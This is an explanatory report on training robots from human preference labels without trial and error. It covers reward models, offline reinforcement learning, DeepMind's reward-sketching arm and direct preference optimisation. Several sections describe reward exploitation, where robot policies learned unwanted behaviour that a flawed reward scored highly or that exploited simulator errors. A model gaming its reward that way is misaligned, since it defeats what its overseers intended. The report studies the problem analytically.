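# Training robots on human preferences without trial and error on the robot

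## How a robot can learn from judgements of recorded behaviour

Preference-based robot learning builds a robot's control program from people's opinions about how the robot behaved. For example, a person watches two recordings of a robot arm folding a pair of shorts, picks the better one, and repeats this a few hundred times. A computer fits a numerical score to those choices and then searches for movements that score well. The approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. It addresses a long-standing problem in that field, which is that nobody can write the reward for most household or medical tasks as a formula, even though people can tell a careful fold from a sloppy one. Engineers have tried the approach on manipulation arms, a robot that dresses people, walking exoskeletons and the planners of self-driving cars.

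A robot's controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A preference label is a judgement that one piece of recorded behaviour is better than another. Feedback is a broader term that also includes scores, success marks and corrections. Because people can judge recordings at a desk, the robot need not be moving while its policy improves. How much of the training happens this way varies a lot between robots.

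### What a failed attempt costs

Standard reinforcement learning is a loop in which the policy acts, the algorithm adjusts it based on the reward, and the new policy acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this loop one of the main obstacles to wider use of the method, since collecting data this way is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or health care. A bad attempt in a video game takes only a moment of computing, but on a physical robot somebody has to wait for the attempt to finish and often has to tidy up afterwards.

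In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint travel and human help that each attempt at a task took on a small six-motor arm they assembled from 3D-printed parts. The arm had two tasks, putting a cube into a tray and taking it out again, so each task reset the scene for the other. In its first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, it made 11 attempts and succeeded in 6. The failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of execution, and a person had to step in once. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and the scheduling rule would have let it repeat this 48-second failure indefinitely. Telrandhe and Sharma had trained the policies on demonstrations and then frozen them, so these figures come from a fairly competent robot that was not learning. A policy that starts from random movement will fail far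 more often.

Random movement also strains the robot. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement-learning research, says that motors, gearboxes and structural parts, among other things, must withstand it, and warns that the robot can get into states from which it can't recover by itself. A human supervisor can take over before something goes wrong, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) points out that constant vigilance tires people and costs money, which limits how long and at what scale such training can run. The review *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical.

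That is generally true, but there are exceptions. A separate survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), describes a system called SERL that learned assembly, cable routing and object relocation on real arms in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. Another system, DayDreamer, taught a four-legged robot to stand up and walk within an hour. Both depended on reliable infrastructure, and SERL also needed automated rewards and resets. The survey still recommends human oversight and physical safeguards during exploration. These conditions are hard to meet when the robot is gripping a person's arm.

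### From comparisons to a score

Earlier preference methods had to generate new movements for people to judge, either on the robot or in a faithful simulator. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed that existing recordings could be used instead. They cut the recordings into clips, show people two of them, and ask which is better. They ask for comparisons because people find these much easier to give than exact scores or expert demonstrations.

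To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone in the field uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. Call the sum over clip A R(A), and likewise R(B) for clip B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

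Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. For each labelled pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

Suppose the network currently gives two clips totals of 2.0 and 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

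The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero, and a label that one clip is better than another does not indicate whether either was acceptable. Someone comparing two dangerous movements will still correctly mark one as better.

The model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, but some robot behaviour is hard to judge that way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one clip it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula correctly but drops the toast. People will disagree about which is better overall, so the network is trained on inconsistent labels. Torne and colleagues let annotators name their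 own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and state a preference on each. The reward model takes the criterion's name and the video as input and outputs a score for that criterion alone. For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 names for their criteria. Labelling was also about 50 per cent faster per judgement, because annotators could make several judgements from one viewing.

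In tests of four tasks on a real Franka research arm, with 20 runs per method per task, this method beat the next best by a reported average of 38 percentage points. With only 20 runs, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of around 11 points, but an average gap of 38 points over four tasks is too large to attribute to chance. One of the rival methods used a single overall preference and was otherwise trained in the same way, so comparing the two isolates the value of the richer labels.

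The usual method starts with a collection of recordings, which can be of any quality and come from any mixture of sources. People label some pairs of clips, and a reward model learns from the labels. The model then scores every step in the archive, most of which no person has looked at. Finally, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy from a fixed set of recordings without new runs, trains the policy on the scored archive. A few labels can be enough. In one simulated maze, Shin and colleagues needed 15 comparisons to score a million recorded steps well enough that the resulting policy came close to one trained on the true reward.

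Shin and colleagues reduced the number of human judgements they needed partly by choosing which pairs of clips to ask about. They trained several reward models from different random starting points and asked about pairs on which the models disagreed. If a fraction p of the models favours the first clip, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when they split evenly. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that this method may ask about behaviour that no good policy would show. Their method also estimates the long-run value of the behaviour in each clip, and asks about pairs where those estimates conflict. With ten comparisons per task on ten simulated arm tasks, it averaged a normalised score of 65.3, against 30.4 for the method of Shin and colleagues, though the older method scored higher on pulling a lever.

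### The trouble with actions nobody recorded

A characteristic failure of offline reinforcement learning is choosing actions for which the algorithm has no evidence. The algorithm chooses between actions by estimating the value of each, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. Suppose that in some situation the archive contains many examples of one action, which support an estimate of 0.6, and no examples of another. The network still returns an estimate for the second action, because it returns a number for any input, and this one happens to be 0.9. A naive learner picks the second action because its estimate is higher.

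A policy that maximises estimated value will systematically favour actions whose values are overestimated, and the estimates most likely to be badly wrong are the ones without data behind them. In online training, the robot tries the action, gets perhaps 0.2 instead of the estimated 0.9, and the algorithm lowers the estimate. Offline training has no such correction. Worse, the algorithm computes the value of each step from the value of the next one, so the false 0.9 also inflates the estimates for the steps that lead up to it. Levine and colleagues show learning curves in which performance first rises and then collapses as training continues, and a larger dataset doesn't generally prevent this.

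This problem is called distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets or creates. It affects plain imitation too. A policy that copies an expert might err on one step in a thousand in situations like those it trained on, which suggests 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. But a mistake can carry the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where further mistakes are more likely. The worst-case bound that Levine and colleagues cite therefore grows with the square of the length of the run, and for 100 steps it is 100 × 100 × 0.001, or 10 mistakes, plus a constant. If experts also label the situations that the new policy itself gets into, the bound falls to 0.1 mistakes plus the constant.

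Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for placing a cube worked the first time they ran it alone but failed all five attempts in a practice loop. Every demonstration had started with the arm in its home pose, but in the loop each attempt started wherever the previous one had ended. Returning the arm to its home pose between attempts fixed the problem.

The main remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. One common version subtracts a penalty from the reward. Let the reference policy be whatever produced the recordings, and let the algorithm maximise average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the reference (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). The best policy under this penalty has an exact form:

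π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, r is the reward, and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In tasks with many steps, the estimated long-run value replaces r. The policy given by the formula maximises the penalised objective because that objective equals β log Z(s) minus β times the divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula. The choice of π does not affect the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals the right-hand side.

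Go back to the two actions with values of 0.6 and 0.9, and suppose that the reference policy takes the well-supported one 99 times in 100 and the doubtful one once. With β at 1, the new policy takes the doubtful action 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.1 the figure is 17 per cent, and at 0.05 it is 80. So β sets how far the policy may trust the estimates over the recordings, and the formula gives no guidance on where to set it. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however rosy its estimate. (The same formula, solved for the reward, leads to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected behaviour without a separate reward model.)

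If the recordings show mediocre behaviour, a policy kept close to them will be mediocre too. Levine and colleagues also describe a case where the penalty for departing from the recordings is plainly wrong. Recordings of random movement cover every action, yet the penalty forces the new policy to remain partly random. A rule that only forbids actions outside the data avoids this. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, build such a rule into preference learning, where it also addresses a problem with the reward model. That model is also a network that returns numbers for behaviour nobody labelled, and a policy may earn a high learned score by behaviour that people did not want, which is known as reward exploitation. Xu and colleagues trace that risk to the same unsupported actions, and exclude them.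 Implicit Q-learning, a popular algorithm, learns its values from recorded actions alone. As a different precaution, OPRIDE gives less weight to future reward where its value estimates disagree most.

### When the judgements make no difference

A cautious algorithm that stays close to recordings of good behaviour may do well whatever the reward model has learned. In that case, the robot's success is not evidence that human preferences mattered.

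Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that offline reinforcement learning can perform well on some tasks even when the rewards carry no information. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for simulated tasks, and trained on each with the true rewards, then with every reward set to the average, then with every reward set to zero. On a hopping-robot dataset of medium quality, the true rewards led to a score of 1,152 and the average reward to 1,193. For each task, they then compared the true-reward score with three alternatives: the average-reward score, the zero-reward score and the score of a random policy. They divided the drop from the true-reward score to the best alternative by the drop to the worst. Five tasks reached their threshold of 20 per cent: two mazes, a traffic-merging problem, a running robot with random recordings, and a kitchen task. The other twelve could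 not be used to distinguish a good reward model from a useless one. Tasks with only expert recordings were the least informative, because imitation already solves them.

They then devised tasks that imitation could not solve. One task used 1,000 recordings of a cart moving at random with a pole hinged to it. A policy trained on preferences for an upright pole balanced it for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another task used recordings of a point moving between random places in an open maze. A policy trained on preferences made steady counter-clockwise laps, although no recording contained a full lap. Most of the preference labels came from a program with access to the true reward, but in a pilot study, all six participants taught the laps successfully.

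*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why training on a wrong reward can work. The experiments covered some 16,000 policies, many trained on rewards that were zero, random or the true reward with its sign reversed. In one example, a grid contains a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings that touched lava stopped early, while those that reached the key could go on for ever. An algorithm that treats anything outside the data as the worst case will favour long recordings over short ones. The long ones lead to the key, so the algorithm learns to reach it almost regardless of the reward. The effect disappeared where good behaviour did not produce longer recordings. Every run of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lasted exactly 1,000 steps, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitation.

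This is partly good news for physical robots. Li and colleagues prove that if the recordings contain only safe situations, and some safe policy exists within them, a sufficiently cautious algorithm will stay in safe situations with high probability, whatever the rewards. In simulated trials, they deleted every unsafe step from the data and ran ordinary algorithms on the rest. These algorithms did about as well as the best specialised safety methods on all but one family of tasks. But if the recordings lean towards behaviour that people don't want, even a perfect reward may not correct it.

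Recordings from real robots usually contain mostly good behaviour, because competent operators make them and stop a run when it goes badly. Training on such recordings can work even when the rewards are wrong, so a claim that preferences improved a robot needs a control. Li and colleagues recommend training again with wrong rewards and comparing the results. The OPRIDE experiments included this control, with every reward set to zero. On a sweeping task, training scored 78.5 with the learned reward and 29.0 with the zero reward, so the judgements helped. On a pushing task, the scores were 59.1 and 57.5, so the judgements made little difference.

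Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoided D4RL in their main tests for this reason. They also question the reward model itself, because in their trials rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula bunched towards the middle of the range and matched the true ones poorly. Their alternative first learns from unlabelled recordings which situations tend to follow from which actions. A list of a few hundred numbers is then enough to specify a task, and the preference labels are used to find that list and refine what the first stage learned. On simulated four-legged robots, with a program standing in for the human judge, cutting the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 reduced performance by only about 10 per cent. But in one test, where a point had to travel to a corner of a square, the method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom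 right. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute the low score to thin coverage of that corner in the recordings and too little preference information about it.

### Four degrees of avoiding trial and error

"Without trial and error on the robot" can mean several things, and the risk to people and machines depends on which.

| Degree | How the policy improves | What the physical machine does meanwhile |
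|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data training | All learning ends before the new policy first runs on the robot | Nothing; the recordings already exist |
| Batch rounds | The policy runs, people judge its runs, and offline training produces the next policy | Carries out each round's policy, failures included |
| Simulation-trained | Trial and error takes place in a simulator, and engineers move the finished policy to the robot | Nothing until the move |
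| Live tuning | Settings change while a person uses the machine, within limits fixed beforehand | Works throughout, with its user |

Training on fixed data, which is offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense, keeps the robot safe while it learns, but the effects of distribution shift appear only when the robot is first used. Training in batch rounds gives up some of that safety to learn from the robot's own mistakes, though a person can review each new policy's record before training the next. The policy of Torne and colleagues can learn either way. When it was trained in rounds, the labels changed as the person judging the folded shorts moved from checking whether each fold happened at all to checking wrinkles and alignment. Levine and colleagues mention a grasping system, QT-Opt, that learned to grasp well from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably once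 it could practise again.

In simulation, failures happen in software, where resetting takes no effort. Levine and colleagues argue that fewer people would go to the trouble of building accurate simulators if learning from recordings worked better. A policy can also come to rely on the simulator's errors. *The Open Ant* reports that policies in its early experiments exploited faulty simulated physics. In live tuning, safety depends mostly on the limits, because the person is already in the machine or next to it when a bad setting comes up.

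The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. While Telrandhe and Sharma were training one of their policies, its error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30, which is normally a sign to stop. Over the same period, the arm went from approaching the cube without grasping it to completing the task unaided. They concluded that for a narrow task, the version to keep should be chosen by its performance on the robot, which requires running several versions, including bad ones. A team that does this after training on fixed data reintroduces some trial and error, and any account of how much it avoided should include the number of versions it tried.

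## DeepMind's block-stacking arm and hand-drawn reward curves

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran an early full-scale trial of this approach on a physical robot. In *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained one arm to lift a green object, to stack it on a red one and to pick up a cloth. They presented the work at a robotics conference in 2020 as *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. The method is now dated, since each task needed its own reward model. The 114 methods surveyed by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* use large pretrained networks so that one evaluator can serve many tasks.

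The arm was a Sawyer with a two-fingered gripper, working over a basket 35 centimetres square. Ten times a second, the policy received images from two or three cameras and readings from the arm's own sensors. It then output seven numbers, which set the gripper's speed along three directions and around three axes, and the speed of its fingers. The policy had no separate program to locate the blocks. The reward had to come from people's judgements of the recordings, because nobody wrote a formula for success.

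### Drawing progress over a video

To label a recording, a person watches it and draws a curve underneath with the mouse, a method Cabi and colleagues called reward sketching. The height of the curve, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot seems to be to finishing the task at that moment. A green band at the top marks the heights that mean "done". Moving the cursor back and forth moves the video with it, and one person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

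Annotators largely agreed on which moments in a recording were better than others, but not on the overall scale. One person might draw a half-finished stack at 0.3 and another at 0.5. The team therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of the frames. A curve over 180 frames, roughly the length of an average recording, puts up to 16,110 pairs of frames in order, while a choice between two clips yields a single label. (The pairs are far from independent, so a sketch is not worth 16,110 separate judgements.)

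The reward model looks at one moment at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Write s(x) for the height that the annotator drew at frame x, and r(x) for the model's output. For two frames of the same recording, where the annotator drew frame b more than 0.2 higher than frame w, the ranking loss is

ranking loss = max(0, r(w) − r(b) + 0.1)

The loss is zero once the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 above the worse one. Pairs whose sketched heights differ by 0.2 or less don't count, so small wobbles of the hand have no effect. A second loss deals with success:

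success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) is above 0.85

success loss = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) is below 0.85

This loss pushes the scores of successful frames up to at least 0.9 and those of all other frames down to at most 0.7. Training minimises the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss.

Suppose an annotator drew two frames at 0.9 and 0.5, and the model scores them 0.60 and 0.58. The annotator's gap of 0.4 is large enough for the ranking loss to apply. The model ranks the frames correctly, but its gap of 0.02 is smaller than the required margin of 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.58 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.08. The first frame should also count as a success, but its score of 0.60 is below 0.9, which gives a success loss of 0.30. The second frame adds no success loss because its score is below 0.7, as it should be. The total loss is 0.08 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.08, and nearly all of the correction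 goes into raising the first frame's score.

The success loss provides the fixed reference point that the Bradley-Terry model lacks, because a curve that enters the green band marks those frames as good enough. The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 also encourages the policy to finish the task, because hovering just short of the goal earns less reward at every step than reaching it. However, the reward model has no memory, so it scores the state of the scene without regard to how the robot got there. A block that the gripper dropped into place may score as well as one it set down gently.

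Later work has kept the idea of ordering moments within one recording. *Event2Reward* (2026), for instance, describes a reward model that learns numerical scores from annotations of which of two moments shows more progress. Asking people for the scores directly worked less well in a comparison reported in *Grana* (2026), with 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Direct scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76 per cent of the annotations passed review. Marking subtasks and the quality of the actions took 1.5 minutes, and 90 per cent passed.

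### Scoring everything the arm had ever done

DeepMind's system saved all of the arm's movements, whatever their purpose. The archive held demonstrations by people steering the arm remotely, attempts by earlier policies at various tasks, and movements generated by a script called the random watcher, which sent the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. The recordings for the block tasks totaled about 193 hours, though another version of the paper gives 208 hours, in 41,000 recordings. Only about 600 of the recordings were complete human demonstrations of lifting or stacking.

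People sketched reward curves on 894 recordings for the lifting task, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for the cloth task. Even the stacking total is only about 3 per cent of the block archive. Some of the sketched recordings came from other tasks, so that the reward model would also train on plenty of behaviour that deserved a low score. The reward model then scored every stored frame, and an offline algorithm trained the policy on the scored recordings. A quarter of each training batch came from recordings of the target task and the rest from the whole archive.

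The algorithm was a variant of D4PG, which trains two networks together. One estimates the long-run value of an action, and the other, the policy, adjusts its actions to raise that estimate. Cabi and colleagues did not add the usual penalty for deviating from the recorded behaviour.

### Results on the arm

The team tested the final policies on the real robot from fixed starting positions, ten for each condition. In the normal condition, the green objects were plain rectangular blocks common in the training data. The hard condition used more varied objects and smaller red objects in scattered places. In the unseen condition, the green objects were new to the policy. A human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives success rates as percentages, in the order normal, hard, unseen.

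| Version | Lifting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80, 80, 50 | 60, 40, 40 |
| Without the random-watcher recordings | 80, 70, 20 | 50, 30, 30 |
| Recordings of the target task only | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Value estimated as a single number | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 0, 0 |

The last row shows the effect of changing the value network, which in the full method predicts a spread of possible outcomes for each action. When it predicted only a single average, most of the success was lost. In the cloth task, the team varied the starting conditions at every attempt, and the policy succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 attempts.

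With ten attempts per condition, one lucky or unlucky run changes a success rate by ten percentage points. Over both tasks, the full method succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts and the version without the random-watcher recordings in 28. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the benefit of the recordings is uncertain. The version trained only on the target task succeeded once in 60 attempts, a gap too large for chance to explain.

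### Why recordings of the task alone were not enough

The failure is surprising at first, because recordings of lifting are the closest match to what a lifting policy should do. The likely cause is distribution shift. The reward model was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the failure.

DeepMind's algorithm was especially vulnerable to this. The policy network shifts towards whatever action the value network rates highest, and recordings of one task show only a narrow range of actions in each situation. With no penalty for leaving that range, the policy can move far outside it towards actions whose value is overestimated. Recordings from other tasks and from random movement show the arm doing many other things in the same basket, mostly to no useful effect, so the value network can learn to rate those actions low. The comparison doesn't prove that variety made the difference,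 because an archive limited to one task is also smaller.

Simulations from the same laboratory support the idea that the algorithm was fragile. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated arm on four tasks with D4PG and with a more cautious algorithm called critic-regularised regression. The cautious algorithm imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those its value network scores highly. D4PG reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true rewards but failed completely with a learned reward, while the cautious algorithm did almost as well with a learned reward as with the true ones. The team offered only an intuitive explanation, that the cautious algorithm uses the rewards to judge actions but acts by something close to imitation. It is unclear why D4PG nevertheless worked on the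 real arm. It may have helped that the sketches gave it a graded measure of progress, whereas the simulated study's reward model learned only to tell success from failure, and that people had corrected the arm's reward model over several rounds.

The tests on the arm varied the data and the value network but kept the reward model fixed, so they do not measure how much the human judgements contributed. In simulation, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the control that Li and colleagues recommend. It used a cautious algorithm and compared a learned reward with a crude rule that gave every moment of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every other recorded moment 0. On a sliding task, the crude rule led to a score of 58, the learned reward to 214 and the true reward to 312. On stacking a toy banana, the scores were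 208, 257 and 300. A better reward clearly helped on the first task but only modestly on the second, though these rewards came from demonstrations and not from sketches.

Żołna and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward lets a policy make use of poor recordings. They doubled the archive for a simulated walking robot by adding only bad runs. The score for plain imitation of every recording fell from 396 to 248, while the score for the policy trained on learned rewards went from 829 to 836. But on a running humanoid, the bad runs cut the reward-trained policy's score from 349 to 254. Keeping every recording can therefore hurt performance, although the DeepMind arm depended on doing so.

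### Delusions

The first reward models for each task mistakenly gave high scores to some unwanted behaviour, and the policies often learned to produce it, which is a case of reward exploitation on a physical robot. Cabi and colleagues called these errors delusions and attributed them to sketches that did not yet cover enough of the situations the arm could get into.

Another robot study from the same year, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), explains how such errors arise in a network that learns to recognise success. The policy reaches states unlike those in the network's training data, and the network wrongly classifies them as successes. How bad this gets depends strongly on the examples of failure. Ruling it out in advance would require failures covering every possible state, which nobody can collect, so the study instead asked a person about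 a modest number of states during training.

In DeepMind's setting, by contrast, the reward model scored only archived frames during offline training, so a delusion had to begin with stored frames that the model had scored wrongly. In principle, a person could look for these frames before the robot moved by watching the recordings with the highest scores. In practice, the team discovered the delusions when it ran the policies on the arm. An annotator then sketched reward curves for some of the episodes where this happened, and the team retrained the reward model with the new curves and trained a new policy. Each task typically took two or three cycles before the reward model's predictions were satisfactory.

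A new sketch may only partly correct a score that is too high. Suppose the model scores a useless frame at 0.95 and the annotator draws it at 0.1. The success loss is 0.25, or 2.5 after weighting, so training pushes the score down hard until it reaches 0.7. Below that, only the ranking loss can lower the score, and only if the annotator drew another frame in the same recording at least 0.2 higher. If the robot did nothing useful for the whole recording, the curve is flat and no such frame exists. The model can then score the behaviour at 0.69, about as high as a nearly finished stack, without any penalty from that sketch. Other recordings may pull the score down further, but this weakness could be one reason a single round of sketches was often not enough.

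### How much of the training was offline

On its project page, *data driven robotics*, DeepMind promises a policy "without the need for additional data from the robot", with the trial and error taking place in the robot's "mind". The patent application, *Data-Driven Robot Control* (Cabi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), describes training the policy for a new task "entirely off-line", which spares the robot wear and tear.

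Both descriptions are accurate for a single training run. Once the archive and the sketches existed, the team could train any number of policies without moving the arm. But it reached the final policies over several rounds. The team trained several policies in parallel, briefly tried the most promising ones on the arm, and saved those attempts. It then added sketches where necessary and trained the next generation on the enlarged archive. The first stacking policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red one but failed, and the third succeeded. They had trained on about 82, 94 and 100 per cent of the data respectively. If those shares refer to the block recordings, the archive grew by around 35 hours between the first policy and the third.

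Some of that growth may have come from people steering the arm or from other tasks, so it doesn't measure how much trial and error took place. Still, the arm carried out flawed policies, and later policies were trained on their failures. In the terms of this report, each policy came from offline learning, but the project as a whole worked in batch rounds. The diagram in the patent application likewise places data storage, sketching and training on computers, while demonstrations, trial runs and evaluation need the robot. The application treats the trial runs as optional, but on the real arm they exposed the delusions.

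Choosing which policy to keep also uses the robot, though perhaps it doesn't have to. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which shares four authors with the arm study, reports that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings, so some choice is necessary. It also reports that recordings alone can rank the candidates reliably if the method of estimating their value is chosen with care. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) describes a method that makes a first estimate from the recordings, then tests the most promising candidates in a small number of real runs.

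In every run on DeepMind's arm, fixed limits applied regardless of what the policy had learned. The point between the gripper's fingertips could not leave a box of 35 by 35 by 15 centimetres, and the gripper could turn by at most 30, 90 and 180 degrees around its three axes. An episode could also end early for safety. These limits kept a faulty policy inside the basket but did not improve its behaviour there, and a limit on position does not by itself limit how hard the gripper presses.

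### A USB plug, learned on the robot

The same team also ran an experiment in which the arm did learn by trial and error. It had to insert a USB plug into a computer's socket using only images from its wrist cameras. People first recorded 100 demonstrations and sketched reward curves for them. The policy then started from scratch, without the archive, and practised on the arm while a person watched and corrected the reward model with new sketches.

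Cabi and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. On average, the policy passed 80 per cent success within eight hours, and the annotator drew about 65 more curves in that time. Eight hours allows at most 1,920 full-length attempts of 15 seconds each. The reward model received corrections during practice, so a person could respond to a bad habit while the policy was still forming it, but only after the robot had acted it out.

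The plug task had tighter limits, with a workspace of 8 by 8 by 15 centimetres and 17.2 degrees of rotation. A separate safety controller kept the plug from pushing too hard. If the arm reached the edge of the workspace, the attempt ended and the algorithm counted no reward from then on, so training favoured policies that stayed away from the edge. The task took far less robot time than the 193 hours used for the two block tasks, but inserting a plug that starts within a few centimetres of its socket is also a much narrower problem than handling a basket of loose objects.

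## Robot arms tuned directly on preferred and rejected motions

The delusions on DeepMind's arm began as errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the policy directly, making preferred motions more probable relative to rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2023, and other groups have since adapted it to robot arms and driving planners.

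### From the penalised optimum to a loss

DPO starts from the best policy under a penalty for departing from a reference, which is the reference probability π_ref(a | s) times exp(r(s, a) / β), divided by Z(s). Normally the reward r is known and the policy is wanted. DPO solves the same formula for the reward instead, a step that Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, set out for robot policies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

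r(s, a) = β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + β log Z(s)

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If both actions start from the same situation, the term with Z(s) is the same for both and cancels, which is fortunate because Z(s) is usually impossible to compute. Write w for the preferred action and l for the rejected one, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss for one pair is then

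loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Suppose the new policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of the preferred motion by 2.72 and divides its probability of the rejected motion by 2.72. The log-ratios are then 1 and −1, a gap of 2. With β at 0.1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the loss is 0.60. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when the two policies were identical, so this sizeable change has reduced it only a little, and the pair continues to push the policy away from the reference. With β at 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.13, and the push has almost stopped.

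Log-ratios of −3 and −5 also have a gap of 2 and the same loss of 0.60, although both motions have become much less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other motions, possibly ones nobody judged. DPO can therefore still favour behaviour without evidence that people prefer it, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

People usually compare whole runs, and two runs soon reach different situations. Vatsa and colleagues handle this by comparing the runs step by step, assuming that each step of the preferred run is probably better than the matching step of the rejected one. That assumption fails when the preferred run starts clumsily and ends well.

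### Policies whose probabilities are hard to compute

DPO needs the probability of a motion under the policy, which is hard to compute for many current robot policies. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a short sequence of movements. Many refinement paths can end in the same sequence, and its probability is the total over all of them.

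The usual approximation relies on how these networks learn. During training, the algorithm adds known noise to a recorded movement and the network guesses the noise. Its squared error tends to be small for movements that the policy would readily produce, so a low error can stand in for a high probability. (Strictly, the errors give only a bound on the log-probability.) Flow-matching policies predict the direction from noise to movement, and the error in that direction serves the same purpose. With E for the new policy's error and E_ref for the reference policy's, the loss becomes

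loss = −log σ(β × [(E_ref(w) − E(w)) − (E_ref(l) − E(l))])

Suppose the reference has an error of 0.50 on both motions, and the new policy has errors of 0.45 on the preferred motion and 0.52 on the rejected one. The bracket is then 0.07. Differences this small need a larger β. With β = 10, the loss is 0.40. The policy can also reduce this loss by getting worse at the rejected motion without improving at the preferred one.

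Vatsa and colleagues avoid the approximation by treating each refinement step as a separate decision. Each step is a random draw from a bell curve that the network specifies, so its probability is easy to calculate, and the steps' log-ratios add up to the log-ratio that DPO requires.

### Folding clothes in a chosen style

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) provide the most direct comparison of these methods on real arms in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*. They used two small UFactory Lite6 arms and up to three cameras. Folding trousers took one arm, while sleeves and T-shirts needed both. Each type of garment had three folding styles, for a total of nine tasks.

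In this study, people steered the arms through folds in each style, and the style determined the label. Nobody compared recordings. For the first style, for example, 60 demonstrations of that style counted as preferred and 60 of the second as rejected, while the reference policy learned from 100 demonstrations of the third. The rejected folds were therefore competent but in the wrong style, so the results show whether a robot can adopt a style, not whether it can learn from someone's judgement of quality.

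Moletta and colleagues compared four losses, including DPO and relative preference optimisation (RPO), with plain imitation of the preferred demonstrations. RPO compares each preferred example with every rejected one in the training batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike.

The third, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs no pairs, only a label of good or bad on each example. Let r be the log-ratio of the new policy to the reference, or its stand-in, and let z be an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference overall. Then

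loss for a good example = −σ(βr − z)

loss for a bad example = −σ(z − βr)

A good example should therefore gain more probability than the average drift, and a bad one should gain less. The team developed the fourth loss, RKO, by adding RPO's idea of weighting to KTO's loss, so that examples resembling one from the other group count for more.

Each policy had ten attempts per task. A complete fold scored 1, and a partial fold earned credit for each correct pick and place. The scores below are averages over the three styles.

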